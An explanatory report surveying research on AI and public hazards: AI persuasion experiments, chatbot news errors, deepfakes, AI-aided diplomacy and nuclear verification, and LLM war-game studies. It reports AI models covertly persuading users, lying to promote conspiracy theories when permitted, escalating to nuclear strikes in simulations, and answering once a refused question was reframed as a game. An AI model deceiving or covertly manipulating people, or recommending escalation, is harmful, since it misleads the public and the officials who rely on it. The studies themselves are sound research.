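Random inspections are a better safeguard because they work even if everyone knows how the model ranks sites. They deter firms with low scores and supply unbiased data for retraining the model. They would also only modestly reduce the number of violators found. As an illustration, if EPA reserved 119 of its 1,190 inspections, or 10 per cent, for randomly chosen sites, and a hypothetical 15 per cent of those sites had severe violations, it would find about 446 severe violators instead of 476, assuming the model's hit rate stayed at 40 per cent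 for the rest. That is 30 fewer, but still far more than the 262 expected from its old method, and EPA could estimate the true rate across all sites to within about six percentage points.

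## Public debate and shared facts

Inspectors can enforce only the rules that politicians give them, and politicians mostly act on dangers that voters care about. Public debate therefore influences which hazards get money and laws. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) made pesticides a political issue in the United States, which banned most uses of DDT ten years later. Debate also gives rules legitimacy, because people are more willing to accept a burdensome rule if they have heard the reasons for it and had a chance to object. No agency has enough inspectors to enforce a rule that most people reject.

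Debate can also correct officials who are wrong. In April 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, began taking its water from a local river but did not treat it to prevent corrosion of lead pipes. Residents complained for more than a year while officials told them the water was safe. In September 2015 a local paediatrician, Mona Hanna-Attisha, announced that the share of young children with high levels of lead in their blood had roughly doubled. State officials disputed her figures at first but accepted them within days, and Flint returned to its old supply in October.

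This worked because both sides eventually accepted the blood tests. AI could make such agreement rarer by helping people manipulate opinion and spread false claims, or more common by giving people accurate information and helping them settle disagreements.

### AI against champion debaters

The largest comparison of human and AI persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. They then texted with either a person or an AI system, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

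| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. The last row covers the 43 who returned and spent eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them, including what it would have written at any point in their own conversations.

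The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI's replies as short and slow as a human's, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from 37 to about 12.

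In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, and people who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

Most of this influence faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was also no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

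Firmer opinions also seem harder to move. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* describes a US experiment on the 2024 presidential election in which a six-minute conversation shifted support for a candidate by nearly four points out of 100. That is still more than a typical political advertisement achieves. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) likewise found that seven leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people.

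### Why one conversation did more than eight weeks

All these participants had agreed to a conversation designed to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

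Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. On a finer scale, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's answers vary), so the open conversation's effect was about 11 times as large.

Much of the gap probably arose because the covert group received so little persuasion. People mostly ask chatbots about other things, so the covert chatbot could argue about the policy only when the subject came up, while the open one could argue about it throughout. Hiding the aim also makes arguments weaker. In a shopping experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), instructing the AI to conceal its intent cut its success rate from about 61 per cent to 40.7 per cent. Timing may have added to the gap, because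 the open conversation came after the eight weeks and its effect had less time to fade.

Political scientists describe persuasion as two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) applies this to chatbots. Most experiments measure only acceptance, because they pay people to read the message. If a campaign's chatbot moved everyone who talked to it by 21 points, but only 5 per cent of voters were willing to talk to it, opinion among all voters would move by about 1 point, and by less once the effect started to fade.

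Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further, arguing that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies, although every campaign and intelligence agency could attempt it. However, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that US campaigns were experimenting with AI text messages before the 2026 midterm elections, mostly to hear from more voters but sometimes to try to persuade them.

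The result from the eight-week trial is reassuring about ordinary chatbots that discuss a subject only when it comes up. It is weaker evidence about an AI companion that a lonely person trusts, or one that raises politics itself. Even a 1-point shift could decide a close election if a company's assistant argued for the same side with most voters.

People may also debate less carefully with AI than with each other. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a machine. This habit is bad for a society that relies on argument to expose mistakes.

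Warnings offer some protection against AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found in two studies with 3,208 people that a short general warning made them harder to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found the same effect when a chatbot disclosed its intent before discussing British policies. A government could require such disclosures, but people running a covert campaign would ignore the rule.

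### Getting news and advice from AI assistants

Relatively few people relied on chatbots for news in 2025. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* for that year, which covered 48 countries and territories, found that 7 per cent of people said they used one for news each week, including 15 per cent of those under 25. A Pew Research Center survey found that about 9 per cent of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes. Chatbot use has grown a lot since, so these figures are probably too low now. More people use AI when they have a decision to make. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues estimated that, around the 2024 general election, 13 per cent of eligible British voters used AI for information relevant to their vote.

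Error rates depend heavily on how researchers test the assistants.

- In 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found a significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. The most common problem was poor sourcing (31 per cent), and 20 per cent had major errors of fact, such as naming Francis as pope after his death.
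- NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about claims it already knew to be false. They repeated the claims 35 per cent of the time in August 2025, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. One reason is that they had stopped declining to answer.
- Hackenburg and colleagues checked the factual claims in their 2026 experiments. Accuracy varied widely, with some models more accurate than the human persuaders and others much less so.

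The broadcasters counted missing or misleading sources as failures even when the facts were right, and NewsGuard chose difficult cases, so neither figure measures how often ordinary answers are false. Both tests also used models that companies have since replaced. The effect on public debate depends on whether people end up better informed than they would have been otherwise. In Luettgau and colleagues' randomised trials, conversations with AI increased political knowledge as much as searching the internet did.

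Readers have trouble catching the errors that remain. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had made things up. Chatbots also answer in private. When a newspaper prints a false claim about a chemical spill, rival papers and experts can object, but they don't see what a chatbot tells a worried parent.

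Advice can change people's behavior without improving their understanding. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) reports a July 2026 experiment with about 4,000 Americans, some of whom were given up to five minutes to discuss inflation with an AI assistant. Most of these participants asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally told them to spend less. The advice changed how their expectations about inflation affected their spending, but left their understanding of the economics largely unchanged. Such advice could save lives in an evacuation by telling people what to do. It is less useful in a debate over whether to build a chemical plant, where citizens have to weigh the reasons themselves.

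### Fake content and the liar's dividend

*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) collected 112 cases of fake content, of which 71 (63 per cent) had political themes. In 58 cases the content misrepresented prominent politicians, often by imitating their face or voice to announce an invented policy. The figures cover only fakes that researchers noticed, and they do not show how many people saw each one, believed it or changed their vote because of it. The study describes the effect on political attitudes as the most fiercely disputed question in the field.

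Fakes can also do harm by casting doubt on real evidence. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the "liar's dividend", because someone caught on camera can claim that the recording is fake, and the claim gets more plausible as the public learns how good fakes have become. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that AI had created the crowd in a photograph of a Kamala Harris rally in Detroit, which thousands of people had attended.

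Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by calling true stories misinformation. In five experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned about real political scandals and then read a denial attributed to the politician. The denials raised support for the politician when the evidence was a written report, but mostly failed when it was a video. They did not reduce general trust in the media. This is the best direct evidence of a liar's dividend, but the experiments took place before anyone could cheaply generate convincing video, so video may now protect less well against false denials.

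AI could make it easier for a company or agency to dismiss outsiders' evidence of a technological hazard. Residents of Flint photographed their brown tap water, and officials today could suggest that AI had made the pictures. Blood tests from a hospital would be harder to dismiss because other doctors can repeat them.

Politicians can also discredit the AI that corrects them. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) had a chatbot explain the consensus among economists to people who held misconceptions. When participants were told that the chatbot was biased against their party, its corrections were 28 per cent less effective.

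### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then replied to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. The result challenged psychologists' earlier doubts that evidence could do much to change a committed believer's mind.

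In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the experiment with 2,193 US adults and removed possible causes one at a time. The standard conversation lowered belief from 80.5 to 69.6 on a 100-point scale. Telling the AI to inform people rather than persuade them, halving the length of its replies, and presenting the exchange as a debate each made no clear difference. When the AI had to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

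In a second experiment with a newer model, the conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 for a chat about an unrelated topic. A single tailored message lowered it by 11.8 points. Public health agencies could use such messages far more easily than long conversations. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suggest that people might do about as well as the model if they had equally good evidence.

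Most participants who had leaned towards believing their theory still did after the conversation, but 16.5 per cent leaned the other way in the first experiment and 23.1 per cent in the second. Participants had volunteered for a paid online study, and the same team ran both the original study and the replication. The 2026 experiments measured belief only immediately after the conversation, so the evidence that the effect lasts comes from the 2024 study.

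Conspiracy theories are harder to counter in a new emergency, because rumours spread before investigators have established much. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested whether conversations with a language model could reduce belief in theories about the attempts to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. The conversations reduced belief even though there was no large body of evidence to draw on, and the effect partly persisted. People who had discussed the first attempt on Trump's life were also less receptive to conspiracy theories about the second. This suggests that such conversations could help during epidemics and industrial accidents, though people who distrust the authorities may never start one.

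### Drafting statements that a group can accept

Debate also has to produce decisions that people with different values can accept. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the "Habermas Machine", a system that helps small groups find common ground. It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who studied how people can reach agreement by reasoning together.

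1. Each member of a group of about five writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model drafts several possible group statements.
3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predictions to select the best one.
4. Members criticise the selected statement, and the system revises it.

The trials involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements gave weight to the minority's criticisms instead of just repeating the majority's view. The team found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly of about 200 people recruited to reflect the British population.

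Nothing was at stake when these groups discussed policy questions. A community deciding where to store nuclear waste would include people who could lose money, and they might write misleading opinions to influence the result. The system also does not check facts, so a group could agree on a statement based on a false belief about radiation.

Later work has tried using AI before a discussion. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) compared three groups: people who first reflected on an issue with an AI's help, people who did a fixed reflection exercise, and people who did neither. By the end of the discussion, opinions in all three groups had moved in the same direction on average, but at different stages. The paper acknowledges that people who changed their minds during reflection might have weighed the issue carefully or been steered by the AI.

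*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) tested whether chatbots could reduce disagreement directly. In an experiment on the war in Ukraine with a representative US sample, polarisation fell by 20 percentage points, and the effect lasted for a month. That is long enough to matter in a referendum campaign, but disputes over hazards such as lead have gone on for decades.

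### Does persuasion favour the truth?

If true claims were easier to defend than false ones, cheap AI persuasion would gradually improve public debate, even if dishonest people used it too. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether truth has this advantage with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued either for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were rated false in fact-checking.

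| AI model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Change when it argued against it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The researchers had given the models permission to lie in every row except the third. With that permission, the models were on average about as persuasive when they promoted a false theory as when they argued against it. Participants also rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it promoted a theory. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the exception. When told to promote a theory, it usually argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points. Under those instructions, 3.6 per cent of its claims were false, compared with 40.7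 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 88.6 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

Truth had some advantages. Arguments against a theory were more likely than arguments for it to change someone's view by a large amount. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard arguments against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard arguments in favour. People were also more careful in public than in private. Far fewer said they would post in support of a theory on social media after hearing the case against it, while the case for it had little effect on what they would post. They wrote only mock posts, so their real behaviour might differ.

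These participants started out undecided, and the results may not apply to people with firm views. But many people are undecided about a new chemical or vaccine when the argument over it begins. Someone defending a harmful product may only need to create doubt, as the lead industry did for decades. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with AI could reduce people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days but could not increase it. If the same is true of people's views about hazards, AI may be better at delaying agreement than at building it.

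Instructing the AI to use only accurate arguments cut the promotion of conspiracy theories by about two thirds and barely affected the case against them. A developer can therefore use this instruction to favour the truth, but someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave it out. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations, the AI still increased belief in the theories. It could select true facts that suggested a false conclusion, so a fact-checker who examined each claim separately would find little to correct.

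Corrections worked when participants received them. After the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and its false claims were rebutted in a second conversation. Belief dropped by 19 points, to below its starting level. The researchers could do this because they had a record of every conversation and could reach everyone the AI had misled, which journalists and health officials usually cannot do.

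## Diplomacy, treaty verification and decisions in a crisis

A country that has settled its domestic debate about a hazard may still need other countries to act, because hazards such as CFCs and fallout cross borders. Countries then have to negotiate an agreement, verify that everyone keeps it, and stop disputes from turning into wars. AI could affect all three, but only verification has much evidence from practice, since inspectors already use AI to monitor nuclear sites. Work on negotiation consists mostly of designs, and work on crises mostly of simulations.

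Few published papers have tested AI on statecraft. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened nearly 80,000 records of research from 2018 to April 2026, mostly by title and abstract. They found 12 such papers, seven of which used strategy games such as Diplomacy. Governments may know more from secret tests.

### Reaching an agreement

Negotiations can fail even when a deal would suit everyone, because each side hides how much it would concede. In the deadlock over test-ban inspections before 1963, the Americans wanted seven a year and the Soviets offered three. Suppose the Americans would have settled for four and the Soviets would have accepted six. Any number from four to six would have worked, but neither side could reveal its limit without weakening its position.

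Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes how AI could find such deals.

1. Each side explains its aims to its own AI delegate, which reads the background documents and asks about anything unclear.
2. The delegates give private information to a neutral AI mediator, which does not pass it on.
3. The mediator searches for terms that every side would like and proposes them.
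4. Each delegate reports back with the proposal and an account of the trade-offs, and people decide whether to accept.

The search could be valuable in itself, because a treaty with ten open issues and three possible outcomes for each has 59,049 potential packages, far more than diplomats could discuss.

Negotiators may still lie to a confidential mediator. In the example above, a mediator that always proposed the midpoint would suggest five inspections. The Soviets could lower that to four by falsely giving four as their limit. But if the Americans also lied and gave six as their minimum, the mediator would conclude that no deal was possible. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, under broad conditions, no procedure can secure every worthwhile deal between a buyer and a seller who keep their valuations private. Forethought accepts such limits but hopes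 to design systems in which lying seldom pays. It also says that the security needed for high-stakes talks isn't possible today, and suggests practising on questions such as what temperature to set in an office.

Some professional negotiators have helped develop simpler tools. In 2024 Zilin Ma and colleagues worked with 32 experienced humanitarian negotiators, who preferred tools that set out the context, options and risks to tools that recommended a strategy. The negotiators also tolerated occasional AI errors. The study did not measure whether AI got them better deals. The Habermas Machine helped groups of citizens find common ground, but those citizens were not bargaining on behalf of governments. Pozniak and Sania add that simulated negotiations rarely measure whether an agreement lasts, or how the order of concessions builds trust.

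AI might also find flaws in a treaty before anyone signs it. Forethought describes a tool that would read draft rules, forecast how members would behave under them and suggest safer wording. Such a tool might have flagged the Montreal Protocol's exemption for feedstocks. A government could also use it to look for loopholes.

All these tools could also help people conspire. Forethought lists price-fixing, crime rings and coups among the dangers. Cartels often collapse because members secretly undercut one another, so software that let members confidentially check each other's prices would make cartels more stable. In an earlier essay, Forethought warned that tools for making binding commitments could start a race to extort opponents with credible threats.

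Forethought replies that someone will probably build these tools anyway, so careful developers should shape them early. It adds that the rest of society could use the tools to organise against conspirators. This reply is weakest for confidential tools, because people can't organise against a plot they don't know about. Treaties need less secrecy than plots do, so diplomats could keep their offers private and still publish the final text.

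### Checking that countries comply

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, ran nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Software can help staff decide which of this information to examine closely.

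Models learn from labelled examples to recognise particular features in satellite images. In *Deep learning applications on satellite imagery datasets for nuclear nonproliferation and counter-proliferation*, Han, Ha and colleagues (2025) tested models that pick out built structures in images of well-known nuclear complexes. An analyst can then compare the structures with those the country has declared. The IAEA uses machine learning on satellite images and scientific publications for this purpose, according to *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States.

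Software can flag unusual shipments in trade records by comparing their description, weight, price and buyer with those of ordinary trade. Identifying nuclear purchases this way is difficult because many nuclear components also have other uses. In 2002 the US government cited Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes as evidence of a nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had most likely wanted them for rockets.

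The clearest measured gain is in reviewing camera footage. Inspectors from Euratom, the European Union's nuclear safeguards body, review thousands of hours of it. *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that a new tool developed by the centre reduced the number of events inspectors had to review from 700 in six months to 11.

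*Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that trains a separate model for each camera and area of interest, because nuclear sites differ too much for one model to suit every camera. The tool starts with a general vision model and adds a small classifier that sorts images into relevant and irrelevant. Inspectors label a few images, and the software applies those labels to similar ones and selects the next images for them to label.

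The drop from 700 events to 11 shows how much work the tool saved. The Joint Research Centre says the tool still spots everything that matters, but it is hard to prove that it would catch a real diversion of nuclear material, because ordinary footage is unlikely to contain one. The IAEA is more cautious. *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, its report on a 2025 workshop, says AI already helps staff review footage and find relevant public information, but cannot replace inspectors or recommend conclusions about whether a country is complying.

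### Why most alerts can be false

That caution makes sense because violations are rare. In a made-up example, software screens 1,000 sites, two of which are breaking a treaty. It detects 95 per cent of violating sites and wrongly flags 1 per cent of compliant ones. On average, it will flag 1.9 violating sites (0.95 × 2) and about 10 compliant ones (0.01 × 998), so only about one alert in six is real. The table shows what would raise that share.

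| Screening method | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% detection, 1% false alarms | 1.9 | 10.0 | 16% |
| 100% detection, 1% false alarms | 2.0 | 10.0 | 17% |
| 95% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 1.9 | 1.0 | 66% |
| First method, then an equally accurate independent check of each alert | 1.8 | 0.1 | 95% |

A second check helps far more than perfect detection, which makes little difference. The second check has to use different evidence from the first, such as a visit or an air sample. A false alert about a factory wastes a day of an inspector's time, but a false accusation about nuclear weapons can damage a treaty or help to justify a war.

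The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) has long dealt with a version of this problem. Its treaty, adopted in 1996, has never entered into force, but its monitoring network is running. The network sends 36 gigabytes of data to Vienna every day, the organisation's head, Robert Floyd, said in Daily News Egypt's *Nuclear test ban body CTBTO opens major SnT conference with Hiroshima warning*. Software combines signals from distant stations into possible seismic events, and analysts review them. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, 2026) studied data in which analysts rejected more than 58 per cent of these events. The rejected events were not suspected bomb tests, and in most cases the software had found an earthquake or explosion where there was none.

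One cause is that the software considers only the stations that recorded a signal. If a station that should have detected an event recorded nothing, that is evidence that the event was not real. Cohen and colleagues built a screening method on this reasoning. Analysts already reason this way, so they can see why the method flags an event as doubtful.

The CTBTO has also developed NET-VISA, a machine-learning system that estimates which set of events best explains all the signals. Le Bras, a scientist with the organisation, reported that NET-VISA had run alongside the older software since January 2018 and significantly reduced the number of missed events. Analysts see the extra events it finds. *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues, 2023) describes further tests in conditions like those of daily operations.

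There is good evidence that machine learning can find weak seismic events, because earthquakes supply plenty of examples to learn from. Evidence about secret nuclear tests is much scarcer. North Korea is the only country known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion this century, and it announced all six of its tests.

Forged images could make both kinds of error more common. A government could publish a fake picture of a rival's missile site to cause a false alarm, or dismiss a genuine picture of its own site as AI-generated. AI makes convincing fakes easier to produce, although forgery does not require it. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, Russia's defence ministry published satellite pictures as evidence that Ukraine was responsible, and independent analysts later concluded that someone had altered them. An agency can protect itself by ordering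 images directly from several satellite companies and comparing them, but journalists and the public usually see only a copy.

Faked records would also be a problem for the confidential AI inspectors that Forethought proposes. An inspector would examine all of a country's records, answer questions that both sides had agreed on, and report whether it had seen enough to be confident. The data would then be deleted. Forethought considers this technically difficult.

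### Language models in war games

Governments are exploring language models for military and diplomatic analysis, so researchers have tested how the models behave in a crisis. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, play national leaders in simulations involving invasions and cyberattacks. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that peaceful actions were more common than escalation. But all five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action.

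The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared how models and 214 national security experts responded to an imagined crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices shifted with details of the scenario.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer simulation with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers, in crises over alliances, resources and the survival of a regime. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

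In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. The other two cases came from a rule that occasionally replaced a player's move with a more extreme one, to represent accidents. No model made a concession, though eight of the 30 options involved one. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

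Deadlines seemed to have a large effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. A tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have thought the model cautious. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so differences between the scenarios may explain part of the gap. The set-up also encouraged risk, because some prompts described a leader's opportunity as one that might not come again, and every game had a winner.

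In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much less nuclear use. They asked eight models to choose between fixed options in 151 scenarios, and varied the country and the wording to collect about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, but chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

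Part of the gap between 95 per cent and 2 per cent arises because each game involves many decisions. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or roughly 31 decisions. If each decision independently had a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, just under half of the games would include it. The rest of the gap is probably due to the pressure to win and to one side's escalation provoking the other. A low rate in single answers is therefore only weak evidence that a model would be safe as an adviser throughout a long crisis.

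The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option at least once and a non-nuclear one at least once. The models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. The difference might be bias or reflect real differences in strategy. In the same group's 2025 benchmark, which tested seven older models on foreign policy more broadly, the advice was often less escalatory for Russia and China than for the United States and Britain.

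The language of a question can change whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game between two invented countries, only one of which has nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Several models had refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use, but all nine took part once the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game.

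Multiple-choice tests can also make models look less cooperative than they are. Two of the eight models Jensen and colleagues tested refused to cooperate on arms control in about 70 per cent of answers. But in a small follow-up that let models reject the listed options, 14 of 24 answers on arms control rejected them and proposed cooperation with conditions.

### What the games show about real leaders

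These experiments measure what models do and are only weak evidence of what a president would do. Kennedy and Khrushchev ended the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 with concessions, including a secret American promise to remove missiles from Turkey. Payne suggests that fear of nuclear war restrained them in a way it does not restrain a model. Payne also says people may be less restrained than they seem, because 80 years without nuclear use in a great-power crisis could partly be luck.

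The results matter more for officials who ask a model for advice. An official who gets a different answer each time might stop trusting the model, or keep asking until it recommends what the official already wanted. Researchers could test this by giving experienced officials the same crisis scenario with and without a model's help. Jensen and colleagues call for such studies. They also call for expert answers to their own scenarios, because their study did not collect any.

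A leader's decision also depends on whether the warning is true. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alert. AI might reduce such errors by combining data from more sensors. But it might also remove the person who notices that an alert makes no sense, or leave that person too little time to object, much as the telegraph shortened the time for reflection.

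### Who controls a nuclear launch

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. They are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel, which has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and North Korea.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That would still allow AI to write the assessment a president relies on. Britain, France and the United States had gone further in 2022, when they promised human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out such a decision.

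No treaty makes these promises binding, and nobody outside a government can easily check them. Analysts can count missile launchers in satellite images, but the images don't show which software sorted the warnings. Governments also have a reason to give up some control to automated systems. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by such systems may be more believable, because a leader would find it harder to back down. Automation would also make it harder to stop a launch after a false alarm.

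## The COVID-19 infodemic as a precedent for crisis response

In an epidemic, millions of people each decide whether to stay at home, wear a mask or accept a vaccine, whereas only a few officials decide how to respond to a nuclear alert. Health agencies used to reach most of these people through broadcasters, newspapers and family doctors. By the time COVID-19 spread in early 2020, many people got their advice from social media feeds, where a ministry's guidance competed with rumours, jokes and a neighbour's bad experience. Social media had therefore changed the institution of public health guidance shortly before the pandemic tested it, and AI may now be changing it again.

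The commentator David Rothkopf coined the word "infodemic" in 2003, during the SARS outbreak, and the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted it in February 2020. WHO's *Infodemic* defines an infodemic as too much information, some of it false or misleading, during an outbreak. True information is part of the problem, because someone who reads ten conflicting accounts may miss the right one. WHO adds that fast communication can fill gaps in what people know.

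### The path from a post to a death

A misleading post about a vaccine can kill someone only if that person sees the post, starts to doubt the vaccine, refuses it and then catches the disease. The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

| Link | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| From post to exposure | Platforms' records of views and shares | Good for links on Facebook in early 2021, patchy elsewhere |
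| From exposure to belief or intention | Randomised experiments | Good evidence of an effect, less agreement on its size |
| From intention to behaviour | Vaccination records for areas with more or less exposure | Moderate, because areas differ in many ways |
| From behaviour to death | Vaccine trials and death records | Very strong |

Most research has covered the middle of this path, and not very well. *The Prevalence, Features, Influencing Factors, and Solutions for COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation*, a systematic review, found 29 studies that linked misinformation to reluctance about vaccines. Only three experiments supported the link, and only four studies connected misinformation to lower vaccination rates. Correlation can mislead because people who already distrust vaccines may seek out posts that agree with them.

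### Experiments on exposure

Sahil Loomba and colleagues (2021) ran one of the first large experiments on COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in September 2020, about three months before the UK and the US began vaccinating. They asked 4,000 people in each country whether they would accept a vaccine, showed 3,000 of them misinformation that had circulated widely that summer and the other 1,000 accurate information, and then asked again. Dunning reports in *Exposure to misinformation could make people refuse a COVID-19 vaccine* that 54.1 per cent of British participants and 42.5 per cent of Americans initially said they would "definitely" accept a vaccine. Misinformation lowered these shares by 6.2 and 6.4 percentage points respectively. Claims that sounded scientific seemed to reduce willingness the most.

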